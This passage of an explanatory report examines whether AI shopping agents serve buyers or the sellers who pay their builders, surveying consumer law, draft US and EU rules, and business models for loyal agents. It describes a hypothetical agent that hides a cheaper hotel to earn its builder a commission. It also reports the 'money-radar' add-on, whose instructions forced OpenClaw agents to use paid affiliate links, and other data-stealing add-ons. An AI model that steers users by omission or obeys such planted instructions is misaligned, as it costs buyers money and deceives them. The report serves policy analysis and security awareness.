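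Even a neutral standard can become a reason to steer buyers if the agent's builder ranks shops higher for supporting its preferred checkout, as OpenAI did with Instant Checkout. An agent could do this without breaking the protocol's rules.

### The argument for independent agents

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue that people need agents that large platforms do not control. They call an agent run by a company such as Google, Amazon or Meta a "platform agent", and one that the user controls an "agent advocate". They also warn against agents from companies that hope to replace today's platforms, because those companies would have the same incentives once they succeeded.

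A shop can track what its customers do on its own site, but an agent may also have access to their email, calendar, budget and purchases elsewhere. A company that owned both could use this information for advertising and make the agent work best with its other services. The longer people used the agent, the more they would lose by leaving.

An agent advocate would avoid these problems, and it could also visit a platform for its user and bring back the useful content without the advertisements or tracking. Leaving a platform could become easier, because the user would deal with the agent and not with any one shop or social network. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar think this would make markets more competitive and give users more say over where their attention goes.

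For such agents to be practical, the public would need access to computing power and capable models that the platforms do not own. Agents and websites would also need open standards for working together safely, and regulators would have to stop platforms from shutting out independent agents.

A company that owns no platform may still put sellers' interests ahead of its users'. Instinct has no shop or social network to protect, but its planned commissions could give it as much reason as Meta has to favour paying sellers. A small company with no other income may find that harder to resist than a large one.

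Platforms would also object that an agent that removes advertisements uses their services without paying. Advertising revenue helps pay for Amazon's store. If agents cut much of that revenue, Amazon might charge sellers higher fees, and sellers would pass some of that cost on to buyers. This is a fair point about who pays, but it does not justify hiding better offers from customers. An agent could leave out sponsored listings and still pay an openly stated fee for access.

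Security concerns are harder to dismiss, because a shop that must admit every agent also has to admit badly made ones, and a malicious program can be disguised as a customer's assistant. Systems that identify agents and limit their permissions reduce the danger, but somebody has to decide which agents qualify. If the large platforms decide, they can exclude competitors in the name of safety. If nobody does, shops will rely on their own blocks, which already stop legitimate agents along with harmful ones.

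For now, an independent builder is in the strongest legal position if its agent works through a browser on the user's own computer, at least under the two anti-hacking laws in the western United States. Perplexity's Comet does this, although the model that decides where to click runs on the company's servers. An agent that ran entirely on the user's computer would give the buyer more control and privacy, but it would probably have to use a smaller model. Smaller models have been among the worst at bargaining and the easiest for sellers to manipulate.

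## What does the law require of the builder?

As of December 2026, no general consumer law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires the builder of a shopping agent to put the buyer's interests first. Existing rules mainly prohibit misleading the buyer, so a builder that discloses its commissions can often favour the sellers that pay them. A bill in the US Senate would impose something close to a duty of loyalty, and an EU proposal would give people more control over how their agents buy, but neither has become law.

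### A hotel that pays the builder

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a well-rated hotel in central Chicago for two nights, at no more than $250 a night. Two hotels fit. One charges $180 a night, has better guest ratings and pays no commission. The other charges $220 a night and pays the agent's builder a 10% commission. The agent proposes the $220 hotel without mentioning the cheaper one, and the user approves it. The user pays $80 more for the two nights, and the builder earns $44.

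If a person hired to make this booking secretly took the $44, they would normally have broken a duty of loyalty, and the client could claim the money. It is much less clear whether the builder of an AI agent owes the same duty.

### Why agency law may not cover the builder

Agency law requires people who act on behalf of others to be loyal to them and to disclose conflicts of interest. The software cannot owe these duties, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it, much like an online form.

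The builder is a legal person, but it may not legally be the user's agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. Someone who uses Muse can give it instructions but has no say in how Meta trains it or which hotels pay Meta. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that imposing a duty of loyalty on builders would probably require new legislation or regulation.

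The builder's duties may also depend on the agent's design. According to Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, an agent that logs in with the user's own credentials works as an extension of the user. If an agent instead deals with shops under its own identity, the company that runs it could be the user's legal agent and owe a duty to act competently. An Instinct agent, which has its own phone number and email address, is closer to the second kind than Comet, which works in the user's browser. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated Comet's Assistant as a tool. That description helped Perplexity keep its access to Amazon, but it would also help a builder deny that it owes users loyalty.

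The user will probably have to pay for the hotel either way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to make binding contracts even if nobody reviews them. One of its rules would let the user cancel a $300 room if the user and the booking site had agreed that the site would check any price above $250 with the user, and the site didn't. Another rule helps people who make a mistake when using a seller's automated system, such as booking 11 rooms instead of one, if the system gave them no chance to correct it. Neither rule helps here, because the $220 room was within the limit and the hotel's system worked properly.

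### What US consumer law already prohibits

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If the builder had promised that payments never influence its agent's choices, the hotel booking would make that promise deceptive. The FTC's case against LendEDU involved a similar promise about rankings.

If the builder had promised nothing, the FTC could still argue that steering is unfair. It would have to show that the practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The user could hardly have avoided a cost hidden from the approval screen, and small losses to many people can add up to substantial harm. But the builder could reply that consumers benefit because commissions pay for a free service. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider an unfairness claim possible but note that the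 FTC's AI cases in 2024 mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer".

The FTC's endorsement guides also call for disclosure of any connection that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. A commission from a hotel seems to qualify, though regulators have yet to show how they would apply the guides to an agent that acts alone. Even if the guides apply, a builder could follow them by disclosing the commission and still let its agent book the more expensive hotel.

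The FTC has also become less independent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies, so enforcement may depend more on the White House (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*).

State AI laws add little protection for shoppers. Most of the broader ones regulate decisions in listed areas such as hiring, housing and insurance. Colorado passed the first comprehensive one but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law focused on transparency.

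### What European and British law already prohibits

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions by any company that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. Since 2022, the directive has also required services that let people search different sellers' offers to explain the main factors behind their rankings, and has banned outright any undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results.

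These rules probably require the builder to disclose the hotel's commission. The builder might argue that a single suggestion is not a list of search results, or that an ordinary commission is not payment for a higher ranking. It would still have to defend leaving out the cheaper hotel against the directive's general ban on misleading omissions. As in the United States, disclosure might be enough to make the booking lawful.

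The EU's Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure by banning companies from favouring their own products and services, but the ban covers only very large companies, in services that the European Commission has designated. It could apply if such a company's agent favoured the company's own travel service, but it would not apply simply because an independent hotel paid commission.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading actions and omissions, whether they come from an employee or a program. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

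### Europe's proposed rules for shopping agents

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Law professor Christoph Busch had called for the act to cover purchasing agents explicitly, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

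Two articles of the proposed Digital Fairness Act cover software that can make legally binding decisions without human intervention, as Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The law firm Bristows reads them as applying even when the user approves each purchase. The first time people use an agent, they would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. They could change this setting at any time. Before asking for approval, an agent would have to state basic facts, including the price and the seller's name.

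The Chicago booking could meet all these requirements because the user would see the name and price of the $220 hotel, even though they wouldn't see the cheaper alternative. The proposal also includes a duty to inform users, meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents". In the experiments with coin jars and e-books, however, people who learned about a conflict of interest did not protect themselves very well.

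*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well enough from problems with AI agents.

The proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations that are widespread in the EU, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). But the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law entered into force. They are therefore unlikely to bind builders before 2028.

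The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model legislation, had already proposed principles for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. The principles attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer, so the Chicago hotel could rely on the booking. They also call for disclosure of conflicts of interest, so the user would learn about the commission, but they would not in themselves stop the builder from accepting it.

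### Stanford's four obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford in August 2026, proposed a duty of loyalty that goes beyond disclosure and has at least four parts.

| Obligation | Effect on the hotel booking |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees | The builder must reveal the 10% commission |
| Do not steer users toward the builder's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests | Choosing a hotel that costs $80 more and has worse ratings probably breaks the duty; a $2 difference might not |
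| Use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use | The builder may not use the travel dates to target advertisements without consent |
| Get consent before certain high-stakes actions | A two-night stay might not count as high-stakes, but moving someone's savings probably would |

The data obligation would apply even if nobody lost money. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it with the rule that lawyers may not trade shares on what they learn from a client, even if the client is not harmed. For example, a builder could not collect information about competing shops from its users' purchases for its own benefit.

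The duty would cover both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent, but only for agents under their control and within the task the user delegated. This could be hard to apply when the two are different companies. For example, Amazon's Buy for Me ran partly on Claude, but Amazon would be the more obvious company to hold responsible for a biased choice of shop.

Congress would have to create this duty. The proposal suggests starting with sectors such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist, so the law might not cover an ordinary hotel booking at first.

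### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, 2026. It would require builders to register with the FTC before using an access point that large online platforms would have to provide for agents. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Platforms could charge reasonable fees and set security standards, but a builder denied access could appeal to the FTC.

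In return for this access, agents would have to protect users' data, act with reasonable care and keep records that users can see. They could not benefit at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. Users could not sign these protections away, so a clause in the terms of service letting the builder favor partner hotels would have no effect.

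The ban on self-dealing may not cover gains by the agent's builder, because it refers to benefits for the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software. In the Chicago case, the builder gains $44 and the software gains nothing. A court might read the ban more broadly, but it would not have to, because the booking probably breaks the other two bans. An $80 loss is foreseeable, and few people expect their agent to hide a cheaper, better-rated hotel. Naming the builder would still make the law clearer.

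The draft has other gaps:

- An agent that never dealt with a large platform would fall outside the law.
- The draft neither bans commissions nor explicitly requires builders to disclose them.
- Agents would have to record their actions, but not explicitly the offers they rejected, which an investigator would need most.
- The FTC could remove a builder from its register but could not stop platforms from dealing with that builder, as CyberScoop notes.

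The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill does not cover agents that work through the user's own browser and does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than they expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the builder.

Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Warner will probably have to reintroduce it. Congress has paid more attention to other dangers from agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing at which Senator Josh Hawley called for making technology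 companies liable when their agents carry out attacks.

### Can a company be loyal to users and to shareholders?

Warner's bill builds on an earlier proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties like those that doctors and lawyers owe to patients and clients.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised the idea in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. They argued that directors of a company such as Facebook already owe a duty to its shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. A company funded by targeted advertising has a constant conflict of interest with its users, whereas a doctor may only sometimes be tempted to order an unnecessary test. Khan and Pozen also worried that a vague duty of loyalty would make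 such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from limiting their size or changing their business models.

Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand that directors break it, just as they cannot demand that a factory pollute a river illegally. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that companies in health care and finance already owe patients and clients duties that sometimes override those owed to shareholders.

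Balkin's reply deals with the legal conflict better than with the financial one. A builder that had to ignore commissions when choosing hotels could still earn more by getting around the rule. That temptation would be weak for OpenAI while Dots run on subscriptions, but stronger for Meta and Instinct, which plan to charge commissions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to put pressure on businesses that rely on advertising and user profiles, and to push builders toward subscriptions or flat fees. That would partly answer Khan and Pozen, because the duty would change the business model as well as the agent's behaviour.

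### Who would catch a builder that broke the rules?

Suppose a builder steers a million bookings a year as it did in Chicago. Users would lose $80 million and the builder would earn $44 million, but nobody would lose more than $80 on a booking, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Most would not know they had lost anything. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that private lawsuits alone would not hold builders to account.

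If the builder had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $880 million ($44 million ÷ 0.05) to make steering unprofitable. The EU's proposed maximum of 6% of turnover would exceed that only if the company's turnover were above about $14.7 billion. Warner's draft would count each affected user as a separate violation. Since the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of its rules, the maximum for a million users would be over $50 billion. A court would almost certainly impose far less, but the draft would allow a penalty large enough to deter a builder that expected to escape detection most of the time.

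A violation would be harder to detect than to punish. Genasci Smith and colleagues want builders to report serious incidents to the FTC, such as a costly booking at a partner hotel. These reports could reveal accidents, but a builder that steered users deliberately would have little reason to report itself. Goodman doubts that current technology can produce reliable records of why an agent made a choice.

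Owens and Law reject the argument that AI is too complex for such a duty. They argue that if builders cannot ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them. Regulators could also run paired tests without knowing how an agent reasons.

Warner's draft would also let independent organisations certify agents. If the FTC brought a case against a certified builder, it would have to overcome a presumption that the builder had complied. The draft bars organisations that get most of their income from a single builder or platform, but one that got a third of its income from each of three builders would qualify, and it might hesitate to fail any of them. Certification would protect buyers better if it required testing the agent as well as reviewing the builder's policies.

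### Would the rules favour the largest builders?

If registration, certification, record-keeping and legal advice cost a builder $1 million a year, a company with 10 million users would pay 10 cents per user, while one with 10,000 would pay $100 per user. Fiduciary duties for annuity brokers improved advice but discouraged firms from entering the market. A similar duty for AI agents could leave buyers with fewer builders to choose from.

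Other parts of Warner's draft would help small builders. A legal right of access to shops would benefit startups more than large companies, which can negotiate access themselves. Builders might also be able to register by attesting that they comply, which would cost less than an inspection. A builder that takes no money from sellers would have fewer conflicts of interest to manage than one that also owns a shop or an advertising business.

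The draft's rules are less carefully written for people who run agents for themselves. Its definition of a provider includes anyone who operates an agent only on their own behalf, so a person running free software on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before their agent could use a large platform's entrance. That person isn't hiding a commission or acting for anyone else, so exempting them from registration would remove this burden without weakening protection against steering. Platforms would still need a way to recognise the agent and block it if it misbehaved.

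## Who could build an agent that is loyal to the buyer?

The builder of a loyal agent would need income that doesn't depend on which seller gets the order. Subscription companies, consumer organisations, banks, employers, public bodies and open-source projects could all find such income, though most of them still have some connection to sellers. Among agents already in wide use, the open-source program OpenClaw comes closest to being loyal, but it has serious security problems. Any independent builder also has to compete with agents that are free to use, whose users seldom see what they lose when the agent steers their purchases.

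### Companies that live on subscriptions

Anthropic is the closest example among large companies. *Anthropic Says Claude Will Stay Ad-Free* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company promised to keep Claude free of advertising and to rely on subscriptions and business customers. But the promise doesn't cover commissions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free*, the company is exploring bookings and purchases that Claude would make for users, and it could earn money from them. Amazon, which runs the largest American online store, is a major investor in Anthropic.

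A company can change how it makes money. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once shared Anthropic's worries about advertising, but OpenAI later decided to sell ads. Paying for a service does not guarantee that it will stay free of ads either. In January 2024, Amazon began showing ads to Prime Video subscribers and charging Americans another $2.99 a month to avoid them.

A builder could make its promise of loyalty harder to break by putting it in the contract. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) examined the consumer terms of leading AI models and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. Consumer Reports suggests that a builder that accepted one could attract users who want an agent they can trust, though it would take on more legal risk.

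Getting people to try an agent that is loyal to the buyer may be harder than getting them to pay for it. Neeva, an ad-free search engine that offered paid subscriptions, closed in 2023. Its founders wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine.

### Consumer organisations and cooperatives

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that has tested products since 1936, doesn't yet offer the public a shopping agent, but it is developing prototypes with Stanford. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* sets out the first uses for an agent that would serve only the consumer.

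Consumer Reports describes one design in which a consumer group would run the agent under the group's own identity. The user would grant it specific permissions without sharing passwords. The main difficulty is that shops would have to recognise the group's agent and agree on how to deal with it.

Consumer Reports gets its money mainly from members' fees, along with donations and grants, and it refuses advertising. But it earns commissions when readers buy through some of the links on its website, and it would have to keep an agent separate from that income. It also hopes to help test other companies' agents, so if it offered its own, it would be judging its competitors. Some of those competitors already take part in its work. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa among the organisations at a workshop on loyal agents.

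Consumer groups also have much less money than the largest AI companies. Consumer Reports has an annual budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what Meta spends on computing. A consumer group could rent a model instead of training one, but it would then depend on the company that built it.

A cooperative belongs to its customers, so any profit from steering them would go back to them as a group. A conflict of interest can still arise through an outside company. Many credit unions, which are cooperative banks, have offered their members a car-buying service run by a company that car dealers pay. Cooperatives also find it hard to raise money quickly, because they can't sell shares to outside investors.

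### Banks, employers and public bodies

A bank already knows what its customers buy, and it could pay for an agent out of interest and account fees. But a bank that issues cards gets part of the fee shops pay on every card purchase, so it earns no fee when its agent advises against buying. Some banks also take commissions. Capital One's shopping tool, which compares prices and looks for discount codes, earns money from the shops where its users buy.

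Consumer Reports has published a standard that would require AI financial products to put the consumer's financial interests first. Banks have so far focused more on their own risks. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), Wells Fargo now holds customers solely responsible for whatever an agent does if they give it their login details, and it reserves the right to block AI tools. A bank with its own agent would have another reason to block competing ones.

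Employers already pay travel agencies to book business trips. In *Why the buy side of agentic commerce is the problem nobody's solving*, the digital consultancy Apadmi expects employers to run AI agents with preferred airlines and approval rules. The employer gains from a lower price, but the agent works for the employer rather than the traveller, so it might properly choose a hotel an hour from the meeting to save $40. An employer could also offer an agent for private shopping as a benefit, but few people would want their manager to be able to see what medicines they buy.

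Public bodies have built comparison services that take no money from sellers. The Australian Energy Regulator runs Energy Made Easy, a free website that compares household energy plans. Germany's government founded the product tester Stiftung Warentest in 1964 and for years gave it public money to make up for the advertising it refused. Neither buys anything for people. A public agent that did would suit markets with standard products, such as energy. But its budget would depend on politics, and it would give a government body a detailed record of what people buy.

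### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw is a free program that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in Austria. By May 2026, five months after its code first appeared, it had become the sixth most bookmarked project on the software site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A nonprofit foundation now looks after it. OpenClaw's announcement gives a figure of 4.5 million new agents a week, which doesn't measure how many people keep using one.

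OpenClaw's developers earn no commission on what it buys. The user usually pays an AI company for the use of a model, at the same rate whichever shop gets the order. Sponsors fund the OpenClaw Foundation, including Red Hat, a business software company (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). OpenAI is another supporter. Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete.me, that it already sponsored the project when he decided to join the company. OpenAI sells a rival agent and advertising, so it could gain if OpenClaw developed slowly or sent more work to OpenAI's models. But anyone can read OpenClaw's code, and if a sponsor changed it to serve its own interests, other developers could copy the program and remove the change.

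An agent whose builder earns no commission still has the biases of its underlying model. If an OpenClaw agent runs on a model that favors products in the top row of a page or with an "Overall Pick" label, the agent will favor them too. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the companies that train, host and develop an agent, and those that supply its tools, all shape what it does.

Add-ons can also bring commissions back. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined one called money-radar, which claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in China and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the add-on downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server, each with a link that credited the publisher for the sale. Its instructions required the agent always to use those links. The publisher could change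 the list at any time to promote whichever product paid the most, without the user installing anything.

Other add-ons stole data. In February 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the add-ons it had analysed were malicious. OpenClaw's marketplace then introduced automatic scanning, but Unit 42 still found five harmful add-ons between February and May, including money-radar. OpenClaw deleted all five. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against such threats, but other researchers have also found problems. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites tests of OpenClaw and five related agents that found significant vulnerabilities in all six.

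Running an agent at home gives its user more control over personal data, but it also puts passwords, files and a long memory of past conversations in one place, as *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains. The owner also has to maintain the program, which most shoppers would rather not do. For example, OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, changed how the program stores its sessions, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises users to back up their data before upgrading.

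### Two purchases a month

Suppose sellers pay a commission of 5%. A $200 purchase earns the builder $10, so two a month bring in as much as a $20 monthly subscription. A household that spends $4,800 a year through its agent therefore brings in $240 a year under either model. A household that spends $1,200 brings in only $60 in commissions, but a subscription would still cost it $240. Agents that are free to use will therefore appeal most to people who shop little.

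A loyal agent also has to save its users more than it charges them. The table assumes that a household makes 50 purchases a year and that the two agents are equally good apart from steering.

| Average loss to steering per purchase | Loss per year | Highest monthly price at which a loyal agent pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $500 | $42 |
| $5 | $250 | $21 |
| $1 | $50 | $4 |

With an average loss of $1 from steering, even a buyer who knew about it would be right to choose the free agent over a $20 subscription, unless the subscription included other things worth having.

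Subscribers may also help pay for other people's agents when shops charge everyone the same price. If half of a shop's sales carry a 5% commission, a household that spends $4,800 a year there through a loyal agent pays about $120 towards commissions through the shop's prices, on top of its $240 subscription.

There is little direct evidence of what people would pay for such an agent. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for one, but that was only about 25 people, and Anthropic's account of the experiment gives no price.

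Cheaper models should help, as they did when OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan. If running an agent cost $3 a month per person, a consumer group could offer one for $4, and it would be worth buying even in the case shown in the last row of the table. But lower costs also help agents that are free to use. A builder that takes 5% of each purchase could cover the same $3 with $60 of purchases a month.

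### Why free agents may still win

Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, asked Muse to clear out old emails. The agent found that a shop had cut the price of some shirts he had just bought and suggested asking for the difference. When the shop refused, Muse suggested wording for a second request, and the shop refunded $54.11. According to NPR, Muse also cancelled one of Lindsey's subscriptions and negotiated a lower price for another, saving about $500 a year.

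Someone who has seen those savings has little reason to look for a $50 loss hidden in a year of purchases, but a subscription appears on their card statement every month. A loyal agent might save the same person $550 and avoid the $50 loss, but its user would notice only that it cost $240 more.

People have faced a similar choice with financial advice. Fee-only advisers take money only from their clients, not from the companies whose products they recommend. The National Association of Personal Financial Advisors, which admits only fee-only advisers, has about 4,500 members, or roughly 1.5% of the about 300,000 financial advisers in the United States. The actual share of fee-only advisers is higher because many never join. Many other advisers take both fees and commissions.

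Independent product testing has a small paying audience too. Consumer Reports has had around 6 million members in recent years, fewer than one for every twenty of the roughly 130 million US households. Its ratings have influence beyond its membership because manufacturers care about them and nonmembers hear about them. An independent agent with few users might likewise put pressure on larger agents if journalists and regulators compared their purchases.

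The investment company Vanguard, which stopped paying brokers to sell its funds in 1977, grew much larger and now manages more than a fifth of the money in American mutual and exchange-traded funds. Its growth took decades, and investors could compare funds' published fees and returns, an advantage that shopping agents lack.

### Several agents and portable histories

A buyer could ask two free agents for the same product and take the cheaper offer. If each agent independently steered 30% of purchases, both would steer the same purchase only 9% of the time. But if the same sellers paid both builders, the agents would tend to steer the same purchases, and the overlap could be close to 30%. The buyer would also have to trust two companies with their emails and payment details.

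People could more easily leave an agent they no longer trusted if they could take their purchase history with them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is working on the Human Context Protocol, which would connect AI models to separate services that store what a person wants the models to remember. A new agent could then immediately learn a household's shoe sizes and favourite brands. Builders would have more to lose if people discovered that an agent was disloyal, but being able to switch easily would not make people more likely to discover it.

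Such a history could also mislead the new agent. If the old agent had steered its user to one brand of coffee for two years, the record would make it look as if the user preferred that brand. The history would also be valuable to sellers. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that the data agents gather could help companies set a different price for each customer.

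### Bargaining for many buyers at once

A seller that won't discount a single order may discount a thousand guaranteed ones. If a shop normally spends $50 on advertising to win each dishwasher customer, it could give every member of a buying group $40 off and still save $10 per sale. Apadmi expects agents to be able to form such groups very quickly from people who never planned to buy together.

Organisations in Britain have sought energy deals on behalf of groups of customers. In 2012 the consumer organisation Which? signed up about 287,000 people and asked suppliers to bid for them, but only around 37,000 switched. In 2018 Ofgem, the energy regulator, told 50,000 customers on expensive tariffs about a deal that a switching service had negotiated for them. About 22% moved to a new deal, compared with less than 3% of similar customers who received no such offer.

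The offer worked well for a public letter, but a supplier that expects most of the group not to switch will offer a worse deal. Agents could solve this by collecting binding orders in advance, such as "buy if the price falls below $550". Finding one dishwasher that suits a thousand kitchens would be harder. The organiser might also accept a fee from the winning seller, which would restore the conflict of interest. In the United States, Consumer Reports (2026) has launched Power Smarter, which aims to lower households' energy costs and build their "collective power", but it is more of an advice service and campaign than a buying group.

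### Rebates and fees based on savings

A builder could accept commissions and pass them on to its users, as cashback websites do with part of theirs. In the earlier coffee-machine example, Seller A charged $200 and paid a $4 commission, while Seller B charged $210 and paid $21.

| Share of commission returned | Buyer's final cost from A | Buyer's final cost from B | Builder keeps from A | Builder keeps from B |
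|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200.00 | $210.00 | $4.00 | $21.00 |
| Half | $198.00 | $199.50 | $2.00 | $10.50 |
| All | $196.00 | $189.00 | $0 | $0 |

If the builder rebates its full commission to the buyer, it has no financial reason to prefer either seller, and B is the better buy. If it rebates half, A is still cheaper for the buyer, but the builder earns $8.50 more from B. A builder that rebates the full commission needs another source of income, and sellers may still raise their listed prices to pay for larger commissions.

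A company could also charge buyers a share of what its agent saves them. Rocket Money, an American budgeting app, negotiates customers' bills and keeps 35% to 60% of the first year's savings, or $105 to $180 if a bill falls by $300 that year. The customer pays nothing if the bill stays the same.

If a shopping agent is paid according to how much it saves the buyer, somebody has to decide what the buyer would otherwise have paid. A shop can invent a $60 saving by labelling a $200 coffee machine "was $260". An independent organisation could check savings against recent sale prices, but an agent paid this way would still have a reason to prefer a cheap machine that breaks after a year.

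The fee also has to replace commissions rather than add to them. If the builder kept 25% of savings and still collected commissions, choosing A over B would earn it $2.50 in fees but cost it $17 in commission, so it would still earn more by choosing B.

### When sellers prefer the disloyal agent

A shop that sells a $200 coffee machine through an agent with a 5% commission keeps $190. It would earn the same by selling the machine for $190 through an agent that takes no commission. Two such purchases a month would save the buyer $20, which would help pay for a subscription to the agent.

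A shop may have reasons not to offer a loyal agent lower prices. Its contract with a larger agent builder could forbid it from charging less elsewhere, as some comparison sites' contracts did. A loyal agent also checks every rival and switches to save a few dollars. Apadmi expects sellers to learn which agents reduce their profit most, then offer those agents less or refuse to deal with them. It also expects shops to keep separate prices for loyalty-scheme members, corporate buyers and the large platforms' agents.

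An independent agent with few users could do little about this. Its users might pay $200 for a machine that a large builder's agent gets for $195, and conclude that the loyal agent was worse at shopping.
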